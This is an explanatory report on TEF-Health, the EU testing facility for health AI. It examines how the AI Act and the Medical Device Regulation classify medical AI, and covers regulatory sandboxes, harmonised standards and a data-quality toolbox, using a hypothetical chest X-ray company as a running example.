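# TEF-Health and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk medical AI

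## How medical AI came to be classed as high-risk, and what TEF-Health was set up to do (2021 to 2023)

The Testing and Experimentation Facility for Health AI and Robotics (TEF-Health) is a publicly funded European network of hospitals, research institutes, metrology institutes and certifiers. Companies that develop medical AI or medical robots can use it to test products in realistic conditions before selling them. It began work in January 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

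Medical software already fell under another law, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. Busch, Kather and colleagues (2024) note in *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* that the MDR does not explicitly cover AI. The AI Act does, and most of its obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a medical product counts as high-risk depends largely on how it is classified under the MDR.

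### The MDR's risk classes and the notified bodies

A product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Software can qualify on its own. Gobert, Rappe and colleagues (2023) explain in *TEF-Health*, their legal analysis for the consortium, that a program that analyses scans for a medical purpose is a medical device, but one that only stores, archives or transmits them is not.

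The manufacturer then assigns the device to one of four classes, based on its intended use and inherent risks. Crutches belong to class I and implantable pacemakers to class III. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR usually determines the class of software.

| MDR class | Software in this class under Rule 11 | Who checks conformity before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | All software that fits none of the descriptions below | The manufacturer alone |
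| IIa | Software that informs diagnostic or therapeutic decisions, or that monitors physiological processes | A notified body |
| IIb | The same kinds of software, where a decision could cause a serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention, or where a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger | A notified body |
| III | Software that informs decisions which could cause death or an irreversible deterioration of health | A notified body |

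The manufacturer of a class I device compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking without outside review, unless the device is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation before issuing the certificate, and the device cannot carry the CE marking or be lawfully sold without it. Devices of every class need a clinical evaluation, a structured assessment of the clinical evidence for their safety and performance. Generally, only class III and implantable devices must also undergo a clinical investigation on human subjects.

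Under the older Medical Device Directive, many software companies had certified their own products as class I. Rule 11 of the MDR moved much of that software into higher classes. According to Muylle, Van Scharen and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices*, manufacturers who had never needed a notified body now had to find one, and there were too few. The number of notified bodies for medical devices had risen from 23 in 11 countries to 42 in 18 by December 2023, but some had long waiting lists and others refused new applicants. Small companies had the most trouble. Some manufacturers withdrew products from the EU, and others considered removing the functions that made their software a medical device. TEF-Health entered this market before the AI Act had added any requirements.

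### How a medical device becomes a high-risk AI system

The Commission set out its reasoning in recital 30 of the 2021 proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces. If a product already has to undergo assessment by an outside body under EU product law, it is "appropriate" to classify an AI system as high-risk when the AI is that product or a safety component of it. Article 6(1) of the adopted Act turns this into a rule with two conditions, and both must hold:

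- The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is a safety component of such a product. Annex I includes the MDR and its counterpart for laboratory diagnostics, the IVDR.
- The listed law requires a third party to assess the product before sale.

A small company might make software that reads chest X-rays and marks areas of possible pneumonia for a radiologist to confirm. The software is a medical device because the company intends it for diagnosis, and Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa because it informs diagnostic decisions. A tool meant to detect a collapsed lung would be harder to keep out of class IIb. If the pneumonia software stays in class IIa, a notified body must assess it. The AI Act then classes it as high-risk, because it is covered by a law listed in the Act and that law requires third-party assessment. It would also be high-risk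 in class IIb or III.

The company is now a "provider", the AI Act's term for whoever develops a system and sells it under its own name, so it has to meet the high-risk duties, which Busch and colleagues list article by article. The company would have to show that its training images are sufficiently representative of the patients whose X-rays the software will read. The software would have to log its own operation, and the radiologist must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The company also has duties on risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity, and after the sale it has to monitor performance and report serious incidents.

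Gobert and colleagues use an example from official guidance to show how the rules treat a device that its maker certifies alone. In this app for couples trying to conceive, the user enters her basal body temperature and the days of her period, a statistical algorithm estimates her fertility, and a red, green or yellow light shows the result. The app is a class I medical device. If a company built the same app with AI, it would be a product under a listed law but would not need third-party assessment, so it would not be high-risk by this route. It could still be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, that can make a system high-risk whatever its MDR class.

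"High-risk" in the AI Act does not mean what "high risk" means in the MDR. Under Recital 31 of the proposal, a product with a high-risk AI label is not necessarily high-risk under its own sector's law. The recital cites the MDR, under which even medium-risk devices need third-party assessment. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a Q&A on how the AI Act and the medical device laws fit together, also keeps the two classifications separate. The law firm Hogan Lovells interprets the rules to mean that a high-risk label under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class. According to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI*, AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III automatically count as high-risk, but ordinary class I devices and devices that hospitals make for their own use do not.

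A company whose medical AI product is in class IIa rather than class I needs a notified body and now also takes on the AI Act's high-risk duties. Because the class depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer states, companies have an incentive to describe their products' purpose modestly.

Recital 63 of the Commission's proposal placed the AI checks inside the assessment that product law already required, to "minimise the burden on operators and avoid any possible duplication". Slides from 2021 in a working paper of the Council of the European Union show the same design. For the X-ray company, this means one notified body and one procedure that also includes the AI checks. Muylle and colleagues expected that procedure to be more demanding than the one for software with the same purpose that runs on hand-written expert rules, and this seems unavoidable.

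In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties and adjusted the route to high-risk status by narrowing the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes falls outside the term, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Within an X-ray machine, AI that limits the radiation dose would presumably still count, while AI that merely sorts the operator's worklist probably would not. The narrower definition does not help the company in the example, because its software is itself the medical device rather than a component of one. The amendment also states explicitly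 that the assessment must cover the quality management system that the AI Act requires, alongside the technical requirements for the AI itself.

### What TEF-Health set out to offer

TEF-Health is one of four testing facilities under the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme for digital technology. The other three serve smart cities, agriculture and manufacturing. Charité, the university hospital in Berlin, coordinates TEF-Health under Petra Ritter, who heads the brain simulation section at the Berlin Institute of Health. According to its website, TEF-Health has 52 partners at 32 sites, grouped into nine nodes. The partners include hospitals, universities, the testing and certification company TÜV, and the French and German national measurement institutes, LNE and PTB, whose role is to help define testing standards.

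Sources differ on how many countries take part in TEF-Health. The project's website gives ten, but the *TEF-Health* page of the University of Žilina, a partner in Slovakia, lists nine: Germany, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. The University of Namur's *TEF-Health* page gives 51 partners from nine countries, which may be an earlier count. The budget is 60 million euros for January 2023 to December 2027. The Commission pays 30 million, and the member states and participating organisations pay the rest.

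TEF-Health offers testing for products that are close to market. The *TEF-Health* page of EBRAINS, the partner that leads business development, lists the services at technology readiness levels 6 to 8. On that nine-step scale, a product at level 6 is a prototype that works in a relevant environment, and one at level 8 is complete and tested. The X-ray company would therefore arrive with working software. It could ask a partner hospital to try the software on site, or test it at one of the virtual centres, which provide data and computing power. It could also get advice on planning a clinical trial. Any technology provider may apply. Small and medium-sized companies pay reduced prices, and larger ones pay market rates.

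Besides testing, the grant agreement covered standards and certification in separate work packages, with TÜV Nord leading the one on certification. The aim was an "agile certification" process for AI medical devices. According to Gobert and colleagues, the products the partners had in mind included surgical robots, nursing robots and remote monitoring of heart failure patients through implants.

Very little of this was open to customers by the end of 2023. For that first year, TEF-Health's roadmap lists market analyses for neurotechnology, cancer, cardiovascular disease and intensive care, a data management plan, and bringing the nodes on board. It puts the first service catalogues in 2024, and services open to applicants across the EU only in 2025 and 2026.

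### Recitals that became "articles"

The 2021 proposal mentioned testing and experimentation facilities in three of its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and explain its aims.

Recital 45 listed testing facilities, along with providers, notified bodies and researchers, among those who "should be able to access and use high quality datasets". It gave the planned European Health Data Space as an example of how they might get that access.

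Under Recital 74, the testing facilities "should possibly contribute to the implementation of this Regulation" and "may provide" technical and scientific support to providers and notified bodies. Under Recital 75, the one closest to medicine, the Commission was to facilitate, "to the extent possible", access to the facilities for bodies that take part in conformity assessment under EU product law. These bodies include the expert panels, expert laboratories and reference laboratories that work under the MDR and the IVDR. They get access to the testing facilities, but the facilities gain no official function in assessing devices. Recital 75 appears almost word for word in the adopted Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 147* page shows.

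Project texts make the same passages sound firmer. The University of Žilina cites them as "Article 74" and "Article 75" of the AI Act. Its quotation from recital 74 starts just after the words "should possibly", which makes contributing to the implementation of the law sound like the facilities' definite purpose. It also leaves out recital 75's "to the extent possible" and says access "shall be facilitated", the wording of a legal duty. The same text appears in *Testing and Experimentation Facility for Health AI and Robotics (TEF-Health)* (2025), an entry for the project's Czech node in the OECD's database of AI policies. That entry dates from October 2025, more than a year after the final Act came out with different numbering.

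Article 74 of the 2021 draft actually dealt with a committee that assists the Commission. In the adopted Act, Articles 74 and 75 concern the authorities' supervision of AI systems, and Article 84 covers bodies for testing AI.

This matters because a recital, unlike an article, is not binding. Courts may use a recital to interpret an article, but not to impose a duty that no article contains. Recitals 74 and 75 alone would not entitle the X-ray company to a test at TEF-Health, oblige a notified body to consider the results, or require the Commission to keep funding the facility. On its page, the University of Žilina argues that testing facilities are among the Act's implementation instruments and "as such will continue to exist" after the first five years of funding. They may, but this does not follow from the recitals. The error was probably an honest mistake by someone who wrote a project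 description with the 2021 proposal at hand, since the consortium's own lawyers called the passages recitals.

### The consortium's legal analysis of December 2023

Those lawyers work at CRIDS, a research centre at the University of Namur in Belgium and the only legal partner in the consortium. Their report, deliverable D2.1, was meant to inform the partners of the rules that apply to their own services, and to help them design services that leave the customer's product compliant "in the end, thanks to TEF-Health services". The second aim is ambitious because, according to the report, TEF-Health is not responsible for that compliance.

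Gobert and colleagues concluded that TEF-Health and its partners will not be the providers of the AI systems they test. The small companies that use the services will normally be the providers, and usually also the manufacturers under the MDR. They made one exception, for a partner that develops its own AI system to deliver a service. A hospital that built an AI tool to grade other companies' software might be an example.

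The report left open whether TEF-Health, or some of its partners, might count as conformity assessment bodies. The draft Act defined these as bodies that perform "third-party conformity assessment activities, including testing, certification and inspection". TEF-Health does testing, so the definition could arguably cover it. The draft required such bodies to be independent of the providers whose systems they assess, and to apply to a national authority for notification. A partner that helps a company improve its product and later judges the same product would have difficulty meeting the independence requirement. Under the MDR, only a notified body can issue the certificate that leads to CE marking. Unless the partner is itself a notified body and acts as one, a TEF-Health test report can only serve as evidence in the company's file, and the X-ray company would still have to join the queue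 for a notified body.

The authors wrote that the consortium "will probably have to offer its services" inside regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company develops or tests AI under an authority's supervision. They had some grounds for this, since the grant agreement called sandboxes a key component of agile certification and the Council's 2021 slides listed "synergies" between sandboxes and the EU-funded testing facilities. But it was still uncertain, because national authorities had yet to set up the sandboxes and the Commission had yet to write the rules for admission.

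The report was based on texts available on 1 December 2023, a week before negotiators reached their agreement on the Act. It therefore gave the partners a comparison of the Commission's, Council's and Parliament's negotiating positions, which differed even on the definition of AI. The Commission's definition included statistical approaches in general and might have covered the fertility app's algorithm. The other two were narrower, and the app could well have fallen outside them. The report omitted the IVDR for reasons of length. It also left the exact relationship between the AI Act and the MDR, arguably the question that matters most to TEF-Health's customers, to a separate document.

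Gobert and colleagues called the report a "living document" and promised to update it once the Act appeared in the Official Journal. The Act was published there on 12 July 2024, but in July 2026 the University of Namur's repository still had the December 2023 version, and no newer one appears to be public.

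## What the adopted AI Act gives testing facilities: support structures and sandboxes (2024 to 2026)

The 2021 draft of the AI Act mentioned testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs) only in recitals. The final Act also names them in an article, Article 58, which deals with regulatory sandboxes. These are the passages that matter most to a facility like TEF-Health:

| Passage | Status | What it says about TEFs |
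|---|---|---|
| Recital 68 | Not binding | They should have access to high-quality datasets |
| Recital 139 | Not binding | Authorities that run a sandbox could let them take part |
| Recital 145 | Not binding | They should contribute to implementing the Act, and can support providers and notified bodies |
| Recital 147 | Not binding | The Commission should open them, as far as possible, to the expert panels and laboratories that work under the MDR and IVDR |
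| Recital 148 | Not binding | The bodies that govern the Act should seek synergies with them |
| Article 58(2)(f) | Binding | The Commission's rules on sandboxes must make it easier to involve them |
| Article 58(3) | Binding | Sandboxes must direct companies to them "where relevant" |

Recital 145 succeeds draft recital 74 and is worded more firmly, without the word "possibly". As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 145* page shows, the facilities now "should contribute" to implementation and "are able to provide" support. The University of Žilina's shortened quotation of the draft is therefore fairly close to the law as adopted.

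The new wording still gives TEF-Health no task of its own. The recital mentions TEFs alongside the AI-on-demand platform (an online catalogue of AI tools) and the European Digital Innovation Hubs (which advise companies on digital technology). It describes what all of them can do within their existing missions. Notified bodies can choose whether to use their support.

### Article 84: testing for the authorities

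Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which serve authorities rather than companies. The article does not mention TEFs, though it may look as if it was written for TEF-Health.

According to the European Commission's *Article 84* page, the structures take on the tasks in Article 21(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general law on market surveillance. That paragraph lists three:

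- testing products at the request of market surveillance authorities, the Commission or the EU network that links the national authorities;
- giving that network independent technical or scientific advice;
- developing new techniques and methods of analysis.

Article 84 also requires the support structures to advise the Commission, the market surveillance authorities and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented. The European Commission's *Recital 152* page gives the structures' purpose as supporting enforcement and strengthening the member states' capacities.

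Suppose the X-ray company from the earlier example has been selling its pneumonia software for a year, and hospitals report that it misses cases on images from portable machines. The market surveillance authority could ask a support structure to test the software and then act on the results. The company would not choose the laboratory or the test, whereas at TEF-Health it orders and pays for the test before selling the software, and decides what to do with the results.

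Article 84 does not specify who may become a support structure. Regulation 2019/1020 sets conditions for "Union testing facilities". The Commission may designate a member state's public testing facility or one of its own. The facility must be accredited and may provide its services only to authorities and other government bodies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1267* (2022) lays down the designation procedure. Article 84 refers only to the list of tasks in Article 21(6) of Regulation 2019/1020, so it is unclear whether the other conditions also apply to AI support structures.

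If the conditions apply, TEF-Health could hardly qualify, because it is a consortium with private members whose main business is serving companies. A public partner such as PTB, the German measurement institute, might have a better chance if it kept this work separate from its services to companies. If the conditions do not apply, Article 84 itself requires only that the advice be independent. Even so, a TEF-Health partner could find it difficult to give independent advice about a former customer's product.

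The duty to designate has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but Article 84 sets no deadline for fulfilling it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record that TEF-Health or any other body has been designated. *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), on the Austrian portal era.gv.at, reports the appointment of a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum. Both advise on the Act, but neither is a support structure under Article 84.

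### How a sandbox works

Sandboxes are the more promising route for TEF-Health because they serve companies that have not yet put their product on the market. Under Article 57, the competent authorities of each member state must set up at least one sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries.

The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to run an EU-level sandbox, but only for systems it supervises itself. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The EU excluded AI related to medical devices from this group, so the X-ray company would almost certainly have to apply to a national sandbox.

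The Act lets each country decide which authority runs its sandbox. FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, argued in a June 2025 brief that market surveillance authorities seem better suited than the authorities that oversee notified bodies, because most of the work is advising companies on compliance. Medical AI will usually need more than one authority, because the amended Article 57 requires sandboxes to involve data protection authorities when a system processes personal data, along with any other authority whose remit covers the system. For the X-ray company, that would normally include the medical device authority.

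The company would go through roughly these steps:

1. It applies, alone or together with a partner such as a hospital. The authority decides within three months, and small companies pay nothing except, possibly, exceptional costs.
2. The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, methods and timeframe. If the software is to be tested in real-world conditions, the plan also covers that testing and its safeguards.
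3. The company develops or tests its software while the authority explains what the law expects. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively mitigate.
4. The authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. On request, it also gives the company written proof of what it completed successfully.

The application terms in the first step come from Article 58(2), which sets out what the Commission's detailed rules must ensure. According to the European Commission's *Article 58* page, those rules must also ensure that participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU.

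The exit report is probably the most valuable thing the company gets from the sandbox. Article 57(7), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's page *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take the report and the written proof "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The notified body still has to assess the X-ray software.

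If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the AI Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57* page, this protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. If the medical device authority did so, the company would be safe from administrative fines under device law. It would still be liable for harm to others, so a patient injured because the software missed a pneumonia during a sandbox test could sue for damages.

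### Why companies might stay away

This protection has limited value. FARI points out that the Act does not expressly allow exemptions from its requirements, so the limit on fines is the main flexibility a participant gets. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that companies may prefer to go straight to harmonised standards and conformity assessment. A company that follows a harmonised standard can gain a presumption of conformity, which a sandbox cannot provide and which means that authorities assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers. The article adds that companies may worry about confidentiality and that some may shop around for the most lenient sandbox.

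For the X-ray company, the choice depends on how unusual its product is. If its software is conventional and good standards exist, a sandbox may only add months of work. The company has more to gain from a sandbox if, for example, its software keeps learning after sale and nobody is sure yet how to show that such a product complies.

### Where TEF-Health could fit in

Article 58 names TEFs twice. Under paragraph 2(f), the Commission's rules must ensure that sandboxes help other organisations take part, and TEFs are one of many examples listed, along with notified bodies, research laboratories and individual researchers. Under paragraph 3, sandboxes must, where relevant, direct participating companies, especially small ones, to services such as guidance on the Act, help with certification, and TEFs.

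Both provisions are binding, which makes them stronger than anything in the 2021 draft, but neither gives TEF-Health a right to take part in a sandbox or obliges an authority to use its results. An authority could probably satisfy paragraph 3 by giving the X-ray company a link to TEF-Health's service catalogue. Article 57(4) says only that authorities "may allow" other organisations to be involved. The European Commission's page about TEFs, updated in September 2026, likewise says they "can" support sandboxes in cooperation with the national authorities. In 2023 the consortium's lawyers had expected that TEF-Health would "probably have to" offer its services inside sandboxes, but the adopted Act allows this without requiring it.

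A closer partnership could help both sides. TEF-Health's partners have radiologists, annotated X-rays and a hospital network, which few authorities are likely to have. The authority and the company could write a TEF-Health test into the sandbox plan, such as comparing the software's accuracy across several hospitals and types of X-ray machine. The results could then go into the exit report, which the notified body must take into account. It would have no such obligation for a test the company ordered on its own.

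It is less clear who would pay. Small companies have free access to the sandbox, but TEF-Health charges them reduced prices. Article 58 does not say whether an outside test in the sandbox plan counts as sandbox access, an exceptional cost or a separate purchase.

The Digital Omnibus also extended Article 60 of the Act to medical devices. Article 60 allows real-world testing outside sandboxes under certain safeguards, and originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The X-ray company can now use it to test its software before sale, together with a hospital that might later use the software. TEF-Health's hospitals already offer something close to this. Other EU rules on testing still apply, so a trial with patients may also have to meet the MDR's requirements for clinical investigations.

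### Late sandboxes and missing rules

National sandboxes were originally due by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

Many countries needed the extra year. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an April 2026 European Parliament briefing by Marcelin, cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures cover 26 of the 27 member states. The Spanish sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and Spain's authority drew on that experience for compliance guidelines it published in December 2025. Spain is not among the nine TEF-Health countries that the University of Žilina lists, so TEF-Health probably could not make much use of the Spanish sandbox to try out its own role.

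The Commission is also late with its detailed rules. It published a draft in December 2025 and collected comments until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, responded in March and described the draft as a set of common rules for all sandboxes under Article 57 (EDPS, 2026). In spring 2026 the draft still had to go before a committee of member state representatives, according to the *AI regulatory sandboxes* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Digital Omnibus expanded the required content in July, so the rules must now also cover how sandboxes are governed and how data protection authorities take part. No adopted version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

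Without these rules, countries have to set their own admission criteria, and TEF-Health cannot know what the nine or ten countries it works in will expect of it. Marcelin also warns that authorities have to recruit and train staff before they know the common requirements, and that some will have far more resources than others.

A separate EU initiative on sandboxes will not fill the gap, because it is a Council recommendation, which is not binding and cannot add exemptions to the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in September 2026 to cover regulatory sandboxes in all fields. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on common principles in early December, recognising that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory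 sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

There have also been sandbox simulations with medical AI. One in Germany involved two start-ups and led to a final report in March 2026 and a roadmap in May. Another, at the hospital in Groningen in the Netherlands, brought together twenty experts. Simulations can help authorities prepare, but they do not protect a company from fines or give it an exit report that a notified body must consider. EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that supports the introduction of AI sandboxes, has its own pilot. The Commission's September 2026 page on TEFs does not name any sandbox or pilot that TEF-Health has taken part in.

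TEF-Health has little time left to establish itself in this role. Its first funding term ends in December 2027, less than five months after the new deadline for national sandboxes. If most countries open theirs only shortly before then, the X-ray company might still be negotiating its sandbox plan when the funding for its test runs out.

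## TEF-Health's work on standards and certification (2023 to 2026)

A company that does not use a sandbox can still show that it complies with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests from the European standardisation organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For example, the X-ray company must use representative training images, and a standard can specify which properties of the images to check and what to record.

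Following a standard is voluntary. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities that doubt a company's compliance then have to prove their case, according to the Commission's FAQ. The X-ray company would still need a notified body, but the two would have fewer points to dispute.

### Ten topics, one finished standard

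In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics (request M/593). The work went to JTC 21, a joint AI committee the two organisations had set up in June 2021. The table matches the topics with the main documents listed in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

| Topic in M/593 | Main European document | Status |
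|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency for users | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | No separate draft on the list | Unclear |
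| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Only EN 18286 appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it applied from 14 October. The standard mainly covers Article 17 of the Act, on the provider's quality management system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerated when it announced, on the standard's release in July, that it "changes everything". The X-ray company can now use EN 18286 to organise its procedures, but it still has no harmonised standard for showing that its training images are good enough or its software accurate enough.

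The standards were first due in April 2025, then in August 2025. *Harmonised standards to the AI Act* (Värri, 2025) draws on JTC 21's working documents and meetings to explain why the work was slow. The experts had to reach consensus on each standard and keep the standards consistent with one another. One draft, on trustworthiness, drew more than a thousand comments in a ballot in late 2024. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards arrive too late or are not good enough.

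### Why medicine has no AI standards of its own

Medical device makers are used to having their own standards, and normally manage risks under ISO 14971 and quality under ISO 13485. For AI, however, the Commission thought that no sector should write its own standards at this stage. It wanted experts from health care, transport and machinery to help write general standards that would work in all their fields. This has some logic, since the Act imposes the same requirements on every high-risk system, and separate standards could easily diverge.

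The general standards are a problem for medical companies, which have to fit them into systems they already run. The draft on AI risk management defines risk much as ISO 14971 does, by the probability and severity of harm, but it also covers risks to fundamental rights such as privacy. Värri reports that companies can't weigh these risks against benefits as they usually would, and must remove them completely.

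This could be a problem for the X-ray company. Its software will miss some cases of pneumonia, and under ISO 14971 the company can argue that the benefit to patients outweighs the remaining risk. But no classifier performs exactly equally well in every group. If the software misses slightly more cases in one ethnic group than in others, and that counts as a risk of discrimination, the company could not use the overall benefit to justify the difference. Värri was describing a draft in early 2025, so the final text may be less strict.

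For companies that already follow ISO 13485, the AI standard on quality management mostly creates extra work by adding requirements to their existing system. It also uses "quality" in a narrower sense, to mean adherence to the AI Act. According to the Commission's FAQ, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, is not a substitute because its goals and definitions differ from those of the Act.

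Värri's best example of the friction is a proposal to make companies consult the people affected by an AI system about how well it respects their fundamental rights. He argues that this would be pointless for a medical device that records signals from the body and uses AI to detect whether a cable has come loose. He is right, but this is an easy case. Patients may well have something useful to say about software that reads their X-rays, particularly if it works less well for people like them. A general standard needs wording that requires consultation for the X-ray software but not for the cable detector, and JTC 21 needs people who know medical devices to help write it.

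### TEF-Health's two work packages

TEF-Health's work package 6, "Standards and Quality", includes the measurement institute PTB and two institutes of the Fraunhofer research organisation. In work package 7, "Certification", TÜV Nord draws on the expertise in testing AI of the TÜV AI Lab, a joint venture of German TÜV companies.

In its slides *Status of JTC 21 Activities*, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 also asks for experts in fields such as health, and for "people who can write (!)".

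Even so, there appears to be no public record that TEF-Health has a seat in JTC 21 or a formal liaison with it. Only national experts, members of the national committees that follow the work, and approved liaison organisations can see the drafts. A researcher from PTB could join through Germany's standardisation body, but only as a national expert. JTC 21's code of conduct also forbids members from attributing unpublished statements to individuals. TEF-Health's partners may therefore have influenced the drafts without any public record of it.

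In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to an Ombudsman document, the organisation whose complaint led to the inquiry had also asked the Commission about the mix of experts in JTC 21.

The Commission also pays for standards work through direct grants to CEN and CENELEC and through StandICT.eu, a programme that has passed on more than 7 million euros to over 900 European experts on digital standards. TEF-Health's contribution has to come mainly from its own research and testing.

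### A toolbox for measuring data quality

The clearest result so far is a collection of methods for measuring the quality of medical data, which builds on earlier work at PTB. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) screened 5,408 studies and kept 120. They extracted 461 terms for aspects of data quality from these studies and merged them into 15 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. The framework lists the properties of a dataset that developers should examine but doesn't include methods for measuring them. All five authors worked at PTB or other Berlin institutions, and it seems fairest to count the framework as PTB's own work.

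Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) then worked with 20 researchers from the consortium's "Standards and Quality" work package on *Metric Hub*. TEF-Health's EU grant, number 101100700, paid for part of the project. The authors come from institutions in seven countries. They reorganised the framework into 26 dimensions and chose the 14 that developers can assess mostly with numbers. For these they collected 60 metrics, each with a card on a public website that gives its definition, possible values and pitfalls.

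A developer uses the toolbox in four steps:

1. Choose the dimensions that matter most for the product's risks and intended use.
2. For each dimension, follow a decision tree, a series of questions about the data that leads to suitable metrics.
3. Calculate the metrics with the help of the cards.
4. Record the choices and the reasons for them, and repeat the measurements to notice changes over time.

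The first question in the tree for accuracy, for example, is whether a "ground truth" exists, such as repeated measurements or a reference method. If so, the developer can compare the data with it. If not, the next question is whether anyone has measured a blank sample, which would show the smallest signal the method can detect. If there is no blank measurement either, the tree leads to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is. The authors admit that entropy is only a rough stand-in for accuracy, but they expect many medical datasets to need it.

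The paper tests the method on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) from 18,885 patients. It uses the trees to select 16 metrics, then applies them to three smaller datasets, each built with a deliberate flaw, to see whether the values change. One dataset has 4,000 men and 1,000 women, one contains recordings from a single type of device, and one has only 250 healthy patients among 5,000.

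To measure the balance between men and women they used the Hill number, which gives the effective number of equally large groups in a dataset. Their figures match the version of the formula that divides 1 by the sum of the squared shares:

- Half men and half women: 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2
- 80% men and 20% women: 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.47

The original dataset scored 2.00 and the flawed one 1.47. For devices, the number fell from 5.59 to 1.00. In the dataset with few healthy patients, the largest diagnostic class was 8.77 times the size of the smallest, up from 3.59 times.

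This is a fairly weak test because the authors altered exactly the properties that the metrics measure, so the results were bound to change. It shows that the method can detect a known flaw, but not that a dataset with better results on these metrics leads to safer software.

The example was more informative where something went wrong. The age range was 298 years because the makers of PTB-XL had recorded every patient over 99 as 300 years old to protect their privacy. The authors could not measure errors in the diagnoses because many recordings had been labelled by only one person. The signals were noisier in the single-device dataset, but the patients' ages and diagnoses also differed, so the device may not have been the cause.

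The toolbox would be useful to the X-ray company before it trains its software. Using the Hill number, the company could discover that nearly all its images come from one type of machine. If two radiologists had labelled each image, the company could calculate how often they agreed beyond chance. It could put the results in its technical documentation and show the notified body why it chose those measurements.

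But the notified body could not use them to pass or fail the product, because the toolbox sets no thresholds. A Hill number of 1.47 might be a serious defect in one product and harmless in another. Becker and colleagues doubt that fixed limits for all uses exist, and suggest general ranges, or perhaps a traffic-light score, as future work. Using the toolbox also gives no presumption of conformity. That would require a harmonised standard, most likely the one on datasets that JTC 21 is still drafting. The committee could usefully draw on Metric Hub, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

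### Agile certification

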